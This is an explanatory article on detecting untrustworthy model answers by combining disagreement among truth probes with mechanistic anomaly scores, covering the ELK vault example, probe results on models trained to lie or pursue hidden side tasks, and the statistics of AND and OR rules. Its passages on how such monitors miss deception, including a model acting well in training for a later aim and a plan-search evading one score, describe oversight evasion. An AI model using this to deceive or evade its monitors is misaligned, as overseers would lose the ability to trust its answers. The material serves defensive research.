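# Combining disagreement among truth probes with mechanistic anomaly scores to detect untrustworthy model answers

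## Truth probes, their disagreement, and anomaly scores

A hybrid detector is a proposed tool for spotting untrustworthy answers from an AI model. It combines two measurements of the model's internal activity. The first is disagreement among truth probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from this activity whether a statement is true. Disagreement about the same statement is a warning sign. The second is a score from mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs on which the model reaches its output by an unusual internal process. Designers can treat the probes' disagreement as the anomaly signal, look for anomalies in what the probes compute, or flag an answer only when both measurements are high. Combining the two measurements helps only if they tend to fail on different inputs.

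Such a tool is needed because models can work out things that their supervisors can't check. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People can rate answers to easy questions reliably, but on hard questions they may reward an answer that only looks right, even when the model contains the information for a better one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The model may represent the tampering internally, but nobody watching the footage can see it.

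*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the same group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a compact version in which a diamond sits in a vault, cameras watch it, and a model predicts what the cameras will record over the next hour. The supervisors want to know whether the diamond will actually stay there. They have a trusted set of examples on which people have checked that the model answered for the right reasons. For the vault, these might be the occasions when somebody went in afterwards and looked.

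### How a truth probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, each activation has 8,192 numbers. Activations encode the model's internal state, but as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, people cannot interpret the raw numbers by reading them.

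A linear truth probe turns one activation into one score. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' behaviour, trained its probe in a typical way. It ran the model Qwen3-32B on four sets of 354 labelled statements: sentences about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. It then recorded the layer 49 activation at the last token of each statement and fitted a single direction that separates the true statements from the false ones.

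In symbols, a probe takes an activation $a$ and computes

$$z = w \cdot a + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation and $b$ is an offset. If the fit is good, $p$ estimates the probability that the statement is true and $z$ is the same estimate in log-odds. A $z$ of 0 means even odds, +2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%.

There are two common ways to choose the weights. Logistic regression finds the $w$ and $b$ that make the human labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means method sets $w$ to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. The builder also has to pick a layer and decide whether to read the last token, average over all tokens, or learn a weighting of them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in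 Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested combinations of these choices on one model for three behaviours, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best layer and the best way of combining tokens varied with the behaviour and the data. So there is no single correct recipe, and a builder can easily make a dozen different probes by varying these choices.

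### Why probes that fit the same data can track different things

Even if all dozen probes classify the trusted set perfectly, they may be measuring different things, as the vault example shows. The question in each row is whether the diamond stays in place.

| Case | Truth | What someone watching the cameras would believe | What the model will answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example, diamond stays | yes | yes | yes |
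| Trusted example, open theft | no | no | no |
| Hidden tampering | no | yes | yes |

The three columns are identical in the trusted rows, so a probe fitted on those rows could track any of them, and more data of the same kind won't show which. Candidate truth features are probes or directions that all fit the trusted data but may track different things. When an activation contains more numbers than there are training examples, some direction will separate almost any labelling perfectly, so a perfect fit is weak evidence by itself that a probe tracks truth.

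In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) prompts a model with a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are therefore the same label on ally trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and opposite labels on rival trials.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to one. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with rewards for deceiving rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial. The probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, so it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial,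 with about twice as many examples to learn from, scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained the information about the true bit.

Another of Jayabahu's results, from two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, bears more directly on hybrid detectors. One probe was fitted on the prompt wording under study and the other was carried over from a reference prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one had a truth AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Performance on ally trials was therefore no basis for choosing between them, but comparing their scores on rival trials would have shown that they ranked those trials in nearly opposite orders. The game is artificial, though. The prompt states the bit, so the probes may just read a retained copy of it. Where the model had to infer the bit, no version Jayabahu tested deceived reliably.

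Human belief is harder to separate from truth, because people write the labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can mark it false after checking a map, but that label doesn't show how the model classifies the sentence. Models also learn largely by imitating human text, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) infers that truth probes probably capture the overlap between accepted belief and fact. Such probes are adequate until a model becomes more accurate than accepted belief.

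There is some evidence that models represent truth separately from what a group of people believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted a probe to distinguish statements that people of a past era believed from statements they considered false, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The paper acknowledges that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a sentence is.

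A probe may also track what the user expects instead of what is true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements became the expected ones. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 on this data, and a probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so Llama-3.3-70B did contain a general truth direction that the narrower training sets had failed to single out.

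*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes in early layers mainly pick up a grammatical distinction, whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, that distinction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a general truth direction. For simple factual statements, probes from later layers pointed in increasingly similar directions. A detector that compared an early-layer probe with a late-layer one might therefore mainly flag negations.

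### Putting a number on disagreement

Probe disagreement is a number for how far the candidate probes' verdicts on one input differ. For two probes, the simplest choice is the gap between their log-odds, $|z_1 - z_2|$. For $K$ probes, one can take the standard deviation around their mean $\bar z$:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k - \bar z)^2}$$

Suppose three probes give log-odds of 3, 2 and 1 on a trusted input. Their mean is 2 and their disagreement is 0.82. On a new input, the same probes give 2, 1 and −3 (probabilities of roughly 88%, 73% and 5%). The mean is now 0, which by itself would look like ordinary uncertainty. But the disagreement has risen to 2.16, because two probes score the input as probably true and the third scores it as very probably false.

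The measured disagreement between probes depends on the scale used. Probabilities of 99% and 99.9% differ by 2.3 in log-odds, although two probes giving those values essentially agree. Comparing probabilities directly avoids this problem but compresses real differences in confidence near 0 and 1. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* also points out that some kinds of probe, including difference-of-means probes, output a distance from a boundary rather than a calibrated probability. A gap between two such scores may reflect only a difference in their scales. Rescaling every probe on the trusted set first is a sensible remedy, and it also provides a baseline for how much the probes normally differ.

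### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Disagreement can help only if at least one candidate probe differs from the others on the bad cases. In the vault example, mechanistic anomaly detection amounts to checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. The method does not try to find the truth feature.

On the trusted set, the image of the diamond is stable because the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light the same way from one moment to the next, and the cameras record that light. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same, but only because the robber studied the original and made something that reflects light the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the normal explanation fails at a different point. ARC suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond and leave it on camera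 for the normal reason. ARC therefore proposes finding the explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted set, then testing whether it still covers each new prediction.

Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs, because how strange an input looks doesn't determine whether the model processes it in an unusual way. Formally, ARC starts with a function $f$ that runs the model and measures some property of its output. It then asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ on a new input $x^*$ comes from the same causes that make $f$ vary on the trusted set. Answering that requires a precise notion of "explanation", which ARC did not have when it made the proposal.

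Practical detectors therefore settle for an anomaly score, a number for how unusual an input's internal activity is compared with the trusted set. A standard one is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $\mu$ be the average activation on the trusted set and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Then

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

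The inverse of $\Sigma$ converts each departure from the average into units of the trusted set's normal variation in that direction.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $x$ and $y$. On the trusted set, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes $D^2 = (x^2 - 1.8xy + y^2)/0.19$. The activation (1, 1) has a distance of 1.03. The activation (1, −1) has the same straight-line distance from the mean, and each of its numbers is just as typical on its own, but its distance under this formula is 4.47 because the two numbers rarely move in opposite directions on trusted inputs.

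*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computed this distance at each layer for models finetuned to answer correctly for one named person and by a faulty rule for another. It also tried restricting the distance to the directions in which trusted activations vary most, because they barely vary in the other directions, where a tiny, meaningless shift can inflate the distance. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 effective dimensions carried most of the variation in an 8,192-number activation.

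The distance is only a proxy for what ARC wanted. It is large when the model's internal state is unusual for any reason, which can happen even when the model answers honestly about an unfamiliar topic.

### Detection and false alarms

Either kind of score can trigger an alarm when it exceeds a set threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it can make a detector look better than it is in practice, where people who must investigate every alarm can use only strict thresholds.

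The probe from *Social Priors* had a median AUROC of 0.96 on 200 new statements, tested in 15 models. But its median detection rate was only 0.50 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 0.76 at 5%. If a detector with a detection rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 1% screened 10,000 answers, 100 of them bad, it would catch 50 of the bad answers and raise 99 false alarms, so about two in three alarms would be false.

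### How well probes do at the end of 2026

The best probes now perform very well on some realistic tasks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of them containing statements that the model had reason to believe were false. They tested the probes on AI agents that pursued a hidden side task during ordinary computer work. The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best monitors that read the agents' actions as text scored slightly lower (0.977 and 0.976) and cost much more to run. Some of these probes are much more complex than linear probes and read many layers and tokens at once.

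Lies that a model has learned in training are harder to catch than lies that a prompt requests. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they held the belief they denied. For detectors based on activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested detectors on seven models of this type and one of their own, and reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. This is probably a large improvement, but its exact size is unclear because the two papers measure detector performance differently.

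Results are weaker when the test data differ from the training data, at least for simple probes on small models. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on role-played deception and got AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other deception datasets. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the relevant information.

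Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes learn shortcuts such as answer length. They appended "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to judge whether that word was correct, balancing the cases so that the answer alone gave no clue. These probes scored 0.69 to 0.76 on questions from the training source and 0.57 to 0.74 on two unseen question sets. Conventional probes scored higher on questions from the training source for two of the three models, but lower in five of six comparisons on the unseen sets.

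Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for people to read. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

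## Three designs for combining the signals

Builders can combine probe disagreement with an anomaly score by feeding the disagreement into the anomaly detector, applying the anomaly detector to the computation behind a probe's output, or running the two measurements separately and raising an alarm only when both are high. In each design, they should fit the probes on one part of the trusted set and use the rest to establish what scores are normal. Probes tend to agree more on their training examples than on new ones, so a detector calibrated on the training examples would raise too many alarms later.

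### Disagreement as an input to the anomaly detector

In the simplest version of this design, the anomaly detector's only inputs are the probes' outputs. The builder fits several candidate probes, runs them on the rest of the trusted set, and records each example's outputs as a list of log-odds. The average and covariance of these lists describe the normal pattern of outputs. For a new input, the builder computes the same list, takes its Mahalanobis distance from the average, and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. One reasonable threshold is the value that only 1% of the remaining trusted examples exceed. Because true and false statements give log-odds of opposite sign, it makes sense to keep separate averages for statements the model endorsed and statements it rejected.

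This distance is sensitive to disagreement because the probes normally agree. If two probes' verdicts have a correlation of 0.9 on trusted inputs, a new input with one verdict one standard deviation above average and the other one standard deviation below has a distance of 4.47. The detector can also flag inputs on which the probes are unanimous and unusually confident, because the distance is 5.13 when both verdicts are five standard deviations above average.

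Alternatively, the builder can compute a single disagreement score and append it to the full activation, but one number is easily lost among many. Suppose trusted activations vary in 100 independent directions, each roughly Gaussian. A normal input then has a squared distance of about 100, give or take 14. A disagreement score four standard deviations above normal, and unrelated to everything else, adds only 16. With three directions instead of 100, the normal squared distance would be about 3, give or take 2.4, and the same 16 would stand out.

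The closest existing implementation of this design is the probe-output detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). It takes the outputs of probes at many layers of a quirky model and measures how unusual they are compared with the trusted set. The probes differ by layer, but they were not chosen to represent rival concepts. Probes at layers 10 and 20 could both track what a person would believe, and would then agree about a hidden theft. The version with probes chosen to represent rival concepts appears to remain a proposal.

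The main advantage of this design is that the detector learns how much the probes normally differ. If an early-layer probe and a late-layer probe routinely disagree on negated sentences, and the trusted set contains such sentences, the detector will treat a gap of that size as normal, whereas a fixed limit on disagreement would flag it every time.

The detector can't learn from trusted examples why the probes differ on a new one. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied a related kind of disagreement, between a probe's verdict and the probability that the model itself assigns to a statement. They found that in many cases the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they got more answers right with high confidence. A gap of that kind involves no concealment, although some researchers had taken such disagreement as evidence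 that models "lie". In other cases the probes and the model's own probabilities did better on different inputs, and combining them improved accuracy. Disagreement therefore carries information, but a detector that treats all of it as suspicious will also flag ordinary uncertainty.

### Anomaly detection on the probe's own computation

The second design examines how the model reached its answer, which the probes' verdicts don't show. ARC illustrates the idea with a model that turns a string of 10,000 bits into a 256-by-256-pixel image. The bits specify which lines, circles, squares and single pixels to draw, and where. Another model, the square detector, fires when the image has a square near the centre. Usually it fires because the bits specified a square there, but with enough clutter it can also fire because four separate lines happened to fall in roughly the right places.

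The square detector's output is the same in both cases, and the images may look much alike, but the earlier steps that drew them differ. ARC therefore wants to treat the image generator and the square detector as one computation and use its activations to tell the cases apart. It expected that training a classifier to do this would work in this toy problem. Anomaly detection, which starts from a description of normal cases alone, seemed much less trivial to ARC.

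In a hybrid detector, the language model takes the place of the image generator and the truth probe takes the place of the square detector. If $h(x)$ is the activation that the model computes for input $x$ at the probe's layer, then model and probe together form a single function:

$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

The detector has to determine whether $f$ gives a high score on a new input for the same reasons as on the trusted set.

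To make that a procedure, the builder needs something measurable to stand in for "reasons". One option is to estimate how much each earlier component contributes to the probe's score. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, are natural components to use. Let $a_j(x)$ be the output of head $j$ and $\bar a_j$ its average on the trusted set. Then

$$e_j(x) = (\bar a_j - a_j(x)) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

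estimates how much the score would change if one replaced the head's output with its average. This shortcut, called attribution patching, saves the builder from rerunning the model once for every head, though the estimate can be poor where the model responds in a strongly nonlinear way. The builder computes the list of effects for each trusted example that the probe correctly scores as true, and records the average and covariance. For a new input that the probe also scores as true, the builder computes the same list and flags the input if it lies too far from the average.

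Suppose only two heads matter. On trusted examples, replacing head A's output lowers the probe's score by about 2.5 and replacing head B's lowers it by about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each and no correlation between them. On a new input, the effects are 0.5 for head A and 2.5 for head B. The probe may give the same score as before, but each effect is four standard deviations from its average on trusted examples, which gives a distance of 5.7.

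This design has an important advantage: it might work even if no available probe tracks truth. Suppose the only probe tracks what someone watching the vault's cameras would believe. During hidden tampering, it wrongly scores "the diamond is in the vault" as true. But that belief follows from the model's representation of doctored cameras, whereas on trusted examples it follows from the representation of a diamond in the vault. If the measured effects capture this difference, the detector can flag the tampering even though the probe is wrong.

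*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes a similar design, called a probe-shift detector. It fits a probe to predict the model's answers on trusted data, then estimates how much less accurate the probe would become under interventions in earlier layers. The anomaly detector takes these estimates as inputs. The interventions include replacing an attention head's output with its average, either entirely or only along the ten directions in which it varies most.

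The probe in that experiment predicts what the model will answer, but the design needs one that predicts what is true. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because nearly all the model's answers on the trusted set are correct, so a truth probe would have almost the same training labels. Still, no one appears to have tested the design using a probe with good independent evidence that it tracks truth.

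Attributions may also not capture "reasons" well enough. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its methods based on attribution patching consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations. If that holds for truth probes too, attributions may add little to an ordinary distance score.

### Harmless novelty

Even with a perfect account of the model's reasons, a detector could flag a correct answer, because an unusual reason can be a good one. In one of the test problems ARC lists, a model has to answer whether at least one of two propositions is true. It may answer yes based on either proposition. If only the first was ever true in the trusted set, a sensitive detector would flag a correct answer based on the second.

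ARC's provisional rule for deciding what to flag shows how this happens. Suppose four explanations account for the diamond appearing safe in 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of cases in the trusted set. The supervisors don't know which explanations are bad, but they prepared the set carefully and believe that bad ones account for less than 5% of it, so only the explanation behind 2% of cases could be bad. The rule flags any new input that depends on an explanation that could be bad. If the rare explanation is harmless, each of those flags is a false alarm. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, since preparing the trusted set more carefully would lower the 5% limit.

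It takes explanations that never occur in the trusted set more seriously. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because somebody tries and the AI stops them, or because somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the detector may rate a clever defence as just as anomalous as tampering. Critics of the approach expect this to be common, perhaps occurring whenever a robber uses an unfamiliar kind of drill. They also doubt that any definition of "the usual reason" could include a successful defence that uses new technology and still exclude tampering.

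ARC replies that an AI restricted to familiar methods could still be very useful, and that in some applications people could give unfamiliar cases extra oversight. It also sketches a fix that uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody attempts a theft, or the AI prevents one, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief who wants the same readings has to interfere with both sensors. The detector could therefore trace the two readings back to their common cause and check that they agree because the diamond is safe. ARC put this idea on hold until it had a workable definition of an explanation.

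### The AND rule

The AND rule is a cruder response to the same problem, and it needs no definition of an explanation. The procedure is short:

1. Fit several candidate truth probes and an anomaly detector on one part of the trusted set.
2. On the rest of the trusted set, compute the probe disagreement $d$ and the anomaly score $s$ for each example. Choose a threshold for each, $t_d$ and $t_s$, that few of these examples exceed.
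3. Flag a new input $x$ only if $d(x) > t_d$ and $s(x) > t_s$.

The hope is that harmless novelty will raise the anomaly score without making the probes disagree. When the AI stops a robber in an unfamiliar way, the diamond is in the vault and a person watching would believe so, so a probe for truth and a probe for belief should both output "yes". The table works through this and other cases, using both probes to classify whether the diamond is in the vault and assuming that each reads its own concept correctly except where the table mentions an error.

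| Case | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Anomaly score | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a theft | yes | yes | low | no flag | no flag |
| AI stops a theft in a new way | yes | yes | high | false alarm | no flag |
| Familiar case, one probe makes an error | yes | no | low | false alarm | no flag |
| Hidden tampering, one probe tracks truth | no | yes | high | caught | caught |
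| Hidden tampering, both probes track belief | yes | yes | high | caught | missed |
| Hidden tampering, processing looks normal | no | yes | low | caught | missed |

The AND rule removes both false alarms, but the detector now misses an untrustworthy answer whenever either signal does. All the candidate probes may have learned to track belief, since the training labels can't rule that out. The anomaly score may also stay low, for example if a model behaved well in training only because doing so served some later aim. When it finally acts against its users, it may be reasoning the same way it did in training. The AND rule is also easier to evade, because a system that searches through many plans for one that passes the detector only has to keep one of the two scores low.

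The rule also misses cases where every probe scores a statement as false but the model asserts it anyway, because the probes agree with one another. Counting the model's own answer as one more verdict can fix this, but it also brings in the mismatches between probes and answers that Liu and colleagues traced to calibration. The anomaly score would then have to screen those out.

A limited literature search found no published test of the AND rule with rival truth probes. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) is the closest in form. It uses two checks on whether a language model is carrying out a request by its normal mechanism. The method copies the model's internal representation of the request from a trusted input into the model while it processes a new input. If the output changes, the model probably wasn't carrying out the correct request before. Both checks reliably raised an alarm on the basic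 data set when the researchers added text designed to distract the model. In another setting, they failed to detect that distractors aimed at the smaller model were changing its mechanism.

The paper reports how often each check fires and how often at least one does (an OR rule). Adding the two separate rates and subtracting the OR rate would give the rate for an AND rule. The AND rate would still be weak evidence about hybrid detectors, because both checks use the same kind of intervention and neither uses a truth probe.

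### Earlier proposals to make several readers agree

The AND rule can't catch hidden tampering unless at least one candidate probe tracks truth. Christiano and colleagues faced the same difficulty with reporters, their term for components that learn to answer questions about what a model knows. Two possible reporters answer every training question correctly. The direct translator puts the model's own knowledge into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage.

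They advised training a variety of reporters and rejecting a plan if any one of them reports tampering, which is an OR rule across reporters. The argument is that a reporter which does well in training and then fails on harder cases has most likely failed by acting like a human simulator, which would report that the diamond is safe. So when one reporter warns of something a person would not have noticed, people should heed the warning even if all the other reporters indicate that the plan is safe. The AND rule is less cautious because people would heed that lone warning only if the anomaly score were also high.

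To make the reporters in an ensemble differ, Christiano and colleagues suggested varying the architecture, the optimisation method and the penalties used in training. They also suggested using different sources of data, including labels from people who would make different mistakes and a small set of extremely careful labels. With an ensemble, researchers could try many such changes without worrying that one of them had accidentally favoured the human simulator. But Christiano and colleagues warned that the argument fails if training rewards reporters for saying alarming things or for differing for its own sake. The same applies to probes, because probes trained to disagree will also disagree on harmless inputs, which makes their disagreement a weak warning sign.

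They also mentioned a use for agreement during training. If supervisors first obtained a reporter they trusted on even one narrow question, they could gain some leverage over a general reporter by requiring it to agree with the narrow one.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions to the problem and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses training many reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and selecting those that agree with the rest. It objects that this can help only if the ensemble already contains direct translators, and that getting even one would capture most of the value. Selection by agreement could also make matters worse. If training favours human simulators, they will outnumber the direct translators and benefit more from the selection. Suppose an ensemble has nine human simulators and one direct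 translator. When there is hidden tampering, the translator is the outlier, so selection by agreement would discard the only reporter that is right. The rule of acting on any single warning would catch the tampering with the same ten reporters.

To make sure that the ensemble would include a direct translator, some entrants proposed showing each reporter a random subset of the model's activations. They hoped that some subsets would contain enough information to report the truth but too little to simulate a person. The Alignment Research Center answered that simulating a person might require far fewer activations than reporting the truth, in which case almost any subset large enough for a direct translator would also be large enough for a human simulator. The same objection applies to getting rival truth probes by fitting each one to a random part of the activation, because the probes may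 use different parts and still all track what people would believe.

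## How much combining helps when errors are correlated

The AND rule lowers the false-alarm rate but misses some bad cases. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the two detectors make errors on the same inputs. If their false alarms are unrelated, they will rarely occur on the same input, and the AND rule removes nearly all of them. If the same harmless oddities, such as an unfamiliar topic, trigger both detectors, the rule removes far fewer.

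### The AND and OR rules

Take one class of inputs, either the bad cases or the normal ones. Suppose detector 1 raises an alarm on a share $a$ of them and detector 2 on a share $b$. If 1 stands for an alarm and 0 for no alarm, the covariance of the two detectors' results is $P(\text{both}) - ab$, and their standard deviations are $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ and $\sqrt{b(1-b)}$. The correlation $r$ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Rearranging gives the rate for the AND rule, and the rate for the OR rule follows from it:

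$$P(\text{both}) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

$$P(\text{either}) = a + b - P(\text{both})$$

Suppose each detector catches 80% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. If the detectors are independent within each class, $r$ is 0, and the AND rule catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of normal ones. If $r$ is 0.5 in both classes, the detection rate rises to 72%, but the false-alarm rate rises about tenfold, to 2.6%. The last column of the table assumes that one answer in 1,000 is bad.

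| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| AND, r = 0 | 64% | 0.25% | 20% |
| AND, r = 0.5 | 72% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| OR, r = 0 | 96% | 9.75% | 1.0% |
| OR, r = 0.5 | 88% | 7.4% | 1.2% |

Out of 100,000 answers, 100 would be bad. One detector would catch 80 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms. An AND rule with two independent detectors would catch 64 and raise about 250 false alarms. If the detectors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the rule would catch 72 and raise about 2,600.

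Even a weak correlation greatly increases the AND rule's false-alarm rate, because independent detectors rarely raise false alarms on the same answer. At $r$ = 0.1 the rate is 0.73%, almost three times the rate for independent detectors, and the share of flags that are right falls from 20% to 8%.

Medical statisticians use the same rules to combine diagnostic tests. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) favour the AND rule for rare diseases, where false positives are the main source of error. Their main formulas assume the tests are independent, and they note that manufacturers don't usually report how the results of different tests depend on each other.

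### Why each class needs its own correlation

An AND rule works better when its two scores are correlated among bad cases and worse when they are correlated among normal cases. With a correlation of 0.5 among bad cases only, the rule in the example would catch 72% of bad cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and 22% of its flags would be correct. With the same correlation among normal cases only, it would catch 64% with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, and 2.4% of its flags would be correct. An AND rule therefore works best with scores that catch the same bad cases but raise false alarms on different normal ones. An OR rule benefits from the opposite pattern, in which the scores catch different bad cases and raise false alarms on the same normal ones.

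An AND rule, which requires both detectors to flag a case, can miss many cases when the detectors catch different ones. Böttcher and colleagues mention COVID-19 tests. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then a PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material, is likely to be negative. Antibody and PCR tests therefore tend to find infections at different stages, and requiring both to be positive would miss many infections. A hybrid detector that used an AND rule would have the same problem if probe disagreement and the anomaly score each caught a different kind of untrustworthy answer.

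Pooling the two classes gives a misleading correlation. In a test set that is half bad cases and half normal ones, the two detectors in the example would have a pooled correlation of 0.58 even if they were independent within each class, because each flags bad cases far more often than normal ones.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with real data, in which patients took the same stool test for colorectal cancer twice. Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, the first test was positive for 129 and the second for 111. Independent tests would both have been positive for about 11 of these patients, but these tests were both positive for 63. The correlation between the two results was 0.479 among patients without cancer and 0.667 among the ten who had it. If the tests were independent and both as accurate as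 the first, an OR rule would be expected to catch 99% of cancers. It caught 90%, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed.

Ten cancers are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the builder of a hybrid detector will probably have the same problem. The trusted set supplies plenty of normal cases for measuring how often false alarms coincide, but confirmed untrustworthy answers are scarce. The rate of coinciding false alarms may also change if users start asking about a topic missing from the trusted set, because both scores may then rise together on harmless answers.

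Even when the correlation is unknown, the share of cases on which both detectors fire can't exceed the smaller of $a$ and $b$ or be less than $a + b - 1$. In the example, the AND rule catches between 60% and 80% of bad cases, and its false-alarm rate is between 0% and 5%. At worst, it could catch fewer bad cases than one detector, or remove no false alarms.

### Comparing the hybrid with a stricter single detector

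Comparing the AND rule with one detector at its original threshold overstates the rule's benefit, because raising that detector's threshold would also reduce false alarms. To show a benefit, the hybrid has to detect more untrustworthy answers than the better of its two detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose each detector's scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in both classes. A detector that catches 80% of bad cases at a 5% false-alarm rate then has class averages 2.49 standard deviations apart. Raising its threshold to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.25% would leave it catching only 37% of bad cases. The AND rule with two such independent detectors catches 64% at the same false-alarm rate, so adding the second detector is well worthwhile.

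With a correlation of 0.5 between the detectors' errors, the benefit almost disappears. The AND rule catches 72% of bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, and a single detector with its threshold raised to match that rate catches 71%. In the original figures the hybrid nearly halves the false alarms, but a stricter threshold on a single detector would have done almost as well.

### Adding the scores

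Score fusion adds the two scores and applies one threshold to the sum. Suppose both scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, their class averages are $\Delta$ apart, and their correlation within each class is $r$. In the sum, the averages are $2\Delta$ apart and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2(1+r)}$. Measured in standard deviations, the separation becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{sum}} = \frac{2\Delta}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}} = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

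For Gaussian scores, AUROC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below a value. A separation of 1.5 gives an AUROC of 0.856. Adding a second, equally good score has these effects:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.856 | 20% |
| Sum, r = 0 | 0.933 | 42% |
| Sum, r = 0.5 | 0.890 | 28% |
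| Sum, r = 0.9 | 0.862 | 22% |

The $r$ in this formula is the correlation between scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between the alarms they trigger. If two Gaussian scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, their false alarms have a correlation of about 0.2. The scores would need a correlation of about 0.8 for the false alarms to reach 0.5. In a paper, "the correlation between two detectors" may refer to either.

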